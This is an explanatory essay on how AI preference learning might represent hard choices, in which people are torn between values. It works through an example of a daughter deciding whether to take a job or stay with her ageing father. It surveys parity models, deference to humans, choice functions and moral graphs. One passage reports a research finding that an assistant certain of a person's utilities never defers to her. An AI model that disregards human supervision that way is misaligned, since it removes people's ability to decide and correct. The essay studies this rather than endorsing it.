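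Wang makes the same point about entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. A system that assigns 50 percent each to going and staying has the highest possible entropy for two options, whether it lacks information, finds the options equally good, or faces a hard choice.

After training on a few thousand comparisons about ageing parents, the five models should converge, while the models with different weights would still disagree because the developer made them differ on purpose. She could also combine the designs by training five models for each of the three weightings. If all five models with a weight of 0.4 favour staying and all five with a weight of 0.6 favour going, the weighting causes the disagreement. If models with the same weighting disagree, she needs more data.

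Detecting a hard choice does not resolve it. Wang calls this the Resolution Problem. The agent would have to form a preference by deliberating, and it does not do that by flipping a coin or by switching off the ensemble and using one set of weights. People can reconsider their aims and reorder their priorities, but Wang knows of no technology that lets an AI agent do this in a comparable way. Some systems can modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but only within a framework that people designed for their own purposes.

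Wang is unsure whether anyone should try to build an agent that can resolve hard choices. An agent that changes its objectives may drift away from ours, and its decisions would be harder to interpret. Some trade-offs between values may also be ones that only people should make. But there may be cases where no person is available and a random pick seems inappropriate. Wang adds that randomizing cuts the causal link between an agent's internal states and its choice. AI agents would therefore have to resolve hard choices themselves if we ever wanted to hold them accountable for those choices, though he calls this a big "if". The problem is less pressing for the daughter, because an assistant that recognises her choice as hard can leave it to her.

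### Handing hard choices to a person

According to The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024), Ruth Chang thinks AI systems should have a fourth possible output besides better, worse and equally good. When the fourth applies, the system defers to a human. She calls this the parity model of AI.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang mentions people who already take part in machine decisions, such as those who must launch an autonomous weapon themselves, can abort a machine's decision, or supply the weights for a formula. In her model, the relation between the options instead determines when a person steps in.

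*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project in which Chang, the roboticist Nick Hawes and others are developing the idea with simplified "toy" models. In one test area, recruitment, a rule-based system compares candidates on the employer's criteria and flags hard choices to the hiring committee. The committee clarifies which values matter most in that case, and its answer affects both the appointment and how the algorithm works afterwards. The team is also prototyping an app based on large language models. A user describes a choice, and the app identifies whether it is hard, goes through the values at stake and asks about commitments that could settle it.

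The faculty's description gives no procedure for telling options on a par from options that are nearly equal, and no test results. It also leaves open how a commitment should change the algorithm. If the daughter commits to the job, the system might keep only the weights at which going beats staying, those above 0.5. If the same choice came up a year later with the small raise, going would win at every remaining weight, and the system would no longer ask her. That would be right if she had committed to her career in general, but if she had committed only to this job, the system should still ask.

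The most obvious drawback of the model is the number of questions people would have to answer. A system that compared a thousand applicants in pairs would make 499,500 comparisons, and if one percent of them were hard, the committee would face almost 5,000 requests. The committee could reduce the number by considering only the applicants near the top, or by settling on weights once for the whole round. Neither option works for driving, because many choices on the road come too fast to hand over, and Wang expects similar trouble in algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses. Chang is involved in an early-stage project on algorithms that would help senior military commanders with hard choices, both in war games, which leave time for reflection, and in the field, which may not.

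Chang's theory also implies that hard choices are common. In her interview with *Cherwell*, she treats chocolate pudding and strawberry ice cream as options on a par. Because she rules out coin flips between such options, a machine that orders dessert would seem to need permission every time. Her chapter distinguishes how options relate to each other from outside considerations such as saving time, so a machine could perhaps flip a coin over dessert because asking isn't worth the trouble. Someone would still have to decide when that reason is good enough, and Wang's view that people may simply pick in minor cases is easier to apply. Chang accepts that her fix will be "expensive" but considers it necessary.

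A standard calculation of when to ask does not help much here. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study an assistant that can act at once, do nothing or defer to the person it serves. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that going is better for the daughter by one point and a 40 percent chance that staying is better by one point. Choosing the job without asking gains 0.2 points on average compared with staying. Asking her gains 0.6 if she knows which is better, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for communicating is less than 0.4 points. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the assistant is certain of her utilities, asking is not worthwhile when there is any such penalty, even if she makes no mistakes.

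The assistant gains from asking only by learning which option is better. In a hard choice neither option is better, so the calculation gives the assistant no reason to ask. A developer who still wants it to defer needs a different reason, such as the daughter's right to decide about her own life.

### Learning from people who may decline to rank

Both proposals need a starting set of weightings or criteria. A developer could learn these from people if the form let them say that they cannot rank two options.

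Benavoli and colleagues describe a method that builds on earlier work on learning choice functions. A choice function takes a set of options and returns the one or more that a person would keep. The method assumes that she has several utility functions and can keep every option that comes first on at least one of them. Given two options, she drops one only if the other is better on every utility function.

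In one example, each option is a number between 1 and 9, and a simulated person has two utilities. Offered 2.8 and 6.8, she keeps only 6.8, because it scores higher on both utilities (9.47 and 3.05, against 7.25 and 1.79). Offered 5.2 and 6.8, she keeps both, because 5.2 scores lower on the first utility (9.1) but higher on the second (8.88). The method starts from a broad range of possible utility functions and rules out those that contradict the observed choices. With 100 choices among 60 options, it recovered the shape of both utilities. It can recover only the order in which each utility ranks the options, because stretching a utility without changing that order doesn't change any choice. The developer also has to decide how many utilities to look for.

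Whether a person keeps a compromise depends on the rule for dropping options. If the daughter's two utilities are her totals at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, holding the job for a year is not the best option on either, so she would drop it. Under a second rule that Benavoli and colleagues discuss, she would keep it, because she drops an option only if a single alternative beats it on both utilities. A developer who assumes the wrong rule will misinterpret the options people leave out.

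People may also decline to rank options because they cannot detect the difference between them. Benavoli and colleagues model this with a threshold σ. A person with one utility keeps both options if their values are within σ of each other. She answers the original question as a torn person would, but responds differently to the small raise. Suppose σ is 0.5 and her weight on work is 0.5. The raise adds 0.2 points, so she cannot tell the job with the raise from the job without it, while the daughter immediately prefers the job with the raise.

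Their analysis also explains what happens when the form forces a torn person to choose. They assume that she combines her two utilities with a weight that varies a little from one choice to the next, around an average of t. To an observer, she then seems to have a single utility and to make mistakes. If d₁ and d₂ are an option's leads on the two utilities, the probability that she chooses it is approximately

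Φ((t d₁ + (1 − t) d₂) / (τ |d₁ − d₂|)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ measures how much the weight varies.

Suppose the daughter's average weight on work is 0.5 and τ is 0.05. Going with the small raise leads staying by 4.4 points for work and trails by 4 for family, so it leads by 0.2 overall. She chooses it about 68 percent of the time. The job with the raise also leads the job without it by 0.2 overall, but she chooses the raise almost every time, because work and family don't conflict in that choice. An ordinary reward model has to predict the same percentage for both pairs, since it uses only the overall lead. A pattern like this in one person's choices is therefore a sign of conflict, although carelessness about hard-to-compare options could also produce it.

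A person's apparent mistakes also affect whether an assistant will accept supervision. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an assistant never defers to a person if it is sure that it knows her utilities and believes that she errs, because it expects to do better by acting than by asking. If she can say that the options are incomparable and chooses rationally, deferring is never dominated, meaning that no other action is better on every utility. This guarantee is weak because acting at once may also be undominated. In their 1,000 simulations, a version of the assistant that ignored its own uncertainty never deferred, but each simulated person had a single utility, so the tests did not cover people with conflicting values.

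Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, keep the evidence for and against an option separate instead of netting it out. They assume that a person has several priorities j with weights ω_j, and let d_j be A's lead over B on priority j. They then calculate

s⁺ = the sum of ω_j d_j over the priorities that favour A, and

s⁻ = the sum of ω_j |d_j| over the priorities that favour B.

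The person is indifferent if the total support for the two options, s⁺ + s⁻, is below a threshold τ_r, because none of her priorities bears much on the choice. She is in conflict if the total is large enough but the difference between s⁺ and s⁻ is less than a fraction τ_κ of it. Otherwise she prefers the option with more support. In the paper's example, a person is indifferent if a runaway trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, but in conflict if it will hit either her mother or a thousand strangers.

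If both of the daughter's weights are 0.5 and the score differences are divided by ten to fit the model's scale, the choice between going and staying gives s⁺ = 0.2 and s⁻ = 0.2, so she is in conflict. Two tips that differ by a comma give zero for both, so she is indifferent. If τ_κ is 0.2, she prefers to go only when s⁺ is at least 1.5 times s⁻. That happens when the work score reaches 10, the same point at which going beats staying for every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. In general, apart from exact ties, Flanigan and Si's conflict rule gives the same results as requiring agreement among all weightings in which each priority's weight can independently rise or fall by up to 20 percent. Their model therefore describes one kind of set of permissible weightings, and a single number sets its width.

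Flanigan and Si tested how well a learner could recover such preferences from simulated people. When these people settled their conflicts in ways the learner did not expect, such as at random or always by the same priority, accuracy fell a great deal on some measures and modestly on others. Letting them report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed, even when a single response covered both conflict and indifference. This is probably because indecision shows that the options lie close to the point where a person's preference would change, whereas a choice shows only which side of that point she is on.

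Their model also shows a limit of every method that asks about one case at a time, because some priorities concern a pattern of decisions. A rater may want an assistant to advise daughters to stay near their parents no more often than it advises sons to, but no single answer to one daughter violates that wish. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single outputs cannot even reveal that the most extreme priorities of this kind exist. Adding a "cannot rank" option does not solve this. They suggest asking people to state their priorities in words and using those statements to interpret their comparisons.

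### Recording the values behind a choice

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting people's values directly, because preference data leave out the reasons behind a choice. Free text is not enough, because a slogan such as "family values" can express a political loyalty as easily as a personal value. The paper instead proposes "thick models of value", which restrict what counts as a value and represent how values support or improve on one another.

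Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that Klingefjord and colleagues developed. It works as follows.

1. A language model interviews each participant about a difficult request, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.
2. The interview moves from the answer a participant prefers to what she would pay attention to in choosing one. The method counts these criteria as values only if they are not merely means to something else. Some people who at first wanted the answer to cite the Bible turned out to care about whether the girl could consult trusted mentors with more life experience.
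3. Participants judge whether somebody would become wiser, in that situation, by moving from one value to another.
4. The judgments form a network of values, the moral graph, and an algorithm identifies the values that participants collectively regard as wisest.

In the test, 89 percent of a representative sample of Americans agreed that both the process and the outcome were fair, even if their own value did not win. That is good evidence that people accept the procedure, but it does not show that the winning values are right or that the graph represents each participant accurately. The method also does not include writing or choosing ChatGPT's answer, so human or AI annotators would have to do that using the winning values.

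Interviews about the daughter's question might yield one value about taking up work she has prepared for and another about being present when her father needs her. Participants might then judge that someone grows wiser by considering whether she could live with either choice without resentment. Edelman and colleagues hope for this kind of improvement. For example, respect for the other person can explain when honesty should come before tact. An answer that raised the question of resentment would teach the daughter something that a score would not.

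The wiser value may still not rank the options, because she might resent losing the job as much as losing time with her father. The graph also combines judgments from many people. If half of them think that one value improves on another and half think the reverse, the cause may again be disagreement between people or conflict within each person, and a developer can investigate which only if the graph keeps each person's judgments separate. If annotators then give each answer one score for how well it fits the winning value, the scores no longer show the conflict. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are "still mostly theoretical". They also leave open how to tell whether an AI system that helps people think about their values is assisting or subtly manipulating them, which matters for a method that relies on a language model as interviewer.

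### A distribution over people who may each be torn

None of these proposals represents both conflict within a person and differences between people. Benavoli and colleagues model one person at a time, as do Flanigan and Si, while a moral graph pools everyone's judgments. A two-level model could represent both. The version that follows combines ideas from the works discussed, but none of them tests it in this form.

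- Functions φ₁ to φ_K score every answer on K values, such as work and family. Everyone shares these functions.
- Each person i has a set W_i of permissible weightings. A weighting w gives each value a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to 1.
- Person i prefers A to B if w₁φ₁(A) + … + w_Kφ_K(A) is greater than the same sum for B at every weighting in W_i. If the sums are equal at every weighting, she is indifferent. Otherwise she cannot rank the two answers.
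- A distribution P describes how common each set W_i is in the population.

Suppose a crowd contains three kinds of people, who differ only in the weights on work that they find reasonable.

| Share of people | Weights on work | Going or staying | Much better job or staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 0.7 only | Going | Going |
| 30 percent | 0.3 only | Staying | Staying |
| 30 percent | 0.4 to 0.6 | Cannot rank | Going |

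If people must choose on the form and the torn people split evenly, 55 percent vote for going. A mixture of two reward functions could reproduce that figure with 55 percent career-minded and 45 percent family-minded people, but it would count every torn person as committed to one side.

A mixture in which everybody has a complete ranking is the special case where each W_i contains exactly one weighting. This representation reproduces any given mixture, such as an ensemble from *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, if the functions φ are the mixture's reward functions, each person puts all her weight on one of them, and P gives each function its share of the mixture. The single torn person is the opposite special case, where P gives probability 1 to one set containing several weightings, so everyone has the same conflict as the daughter. If that set contains only one weighting,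 the result is an ordinary reward model.

Other recent work comes close to parts of this model. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers one function for each value and then a separate value system for each agent, which resembles the shared functions φ weighted differently for each person. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) represents each participant by a profile of how often each value won in their choices, arguing that people's trade-offs depend on the scenario and do not follow a fixed ranking of values. But a profile evenly balanced between honesty and equity could belong to someone who is torn in every case or to someone who is sure each time but decides differently in different situations.

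The two-level model needs more data from each person than developers usually collect. For two values with known scores, a person's range runs from the lowest to the highest weight she accepts. A developer can test a weight by adjusting the job offer so that going and staying tie at that weight. The daughter's answer then shows whether her range lies above the weight, below it or on both sides of it. If she answers without error and each question halves the remaining interval, five questions locate one end to within about 0.03, and ten are enough for both. But datasets such as PRISM hold little data on each user, and with many values the sets of accepted weights have far more complicated shapes. In practice, the developer would have to assume that the sets have a simple form, such as Flanigan and Si's single width, and pool the answers of similar people.

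The form must also offer "equally good" and "cannot rank" as separate answers. Without "cannot rank", a developer could fit nearly every dataset by assuming that everyone is completely torn, because a person who finds every weighting of the values reasonable could make any forced choice except picking an answer that loses on all values. To use forced choices as well, the developer would need a separate assumption about how torn people make them. Making a commitment would also change the set of weightings a person finds reasonable, as in the Parity Model.

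With such a model, an assistant could advise the first two groups in the table directly and ask the third group what matters to them. But when one policy has to cover everybody, the developer must decide how to count people who cannot rank the options. If they abstain, 57 percent of the rest favour going. If each counts as half a vote for each side, going gets 55 percent. If a policy needs the definite support of more than half the population, going fails because only 40 percent definitely support it. The model identifies the three groups, but choosing among these counting rules is a question of fairness between people.
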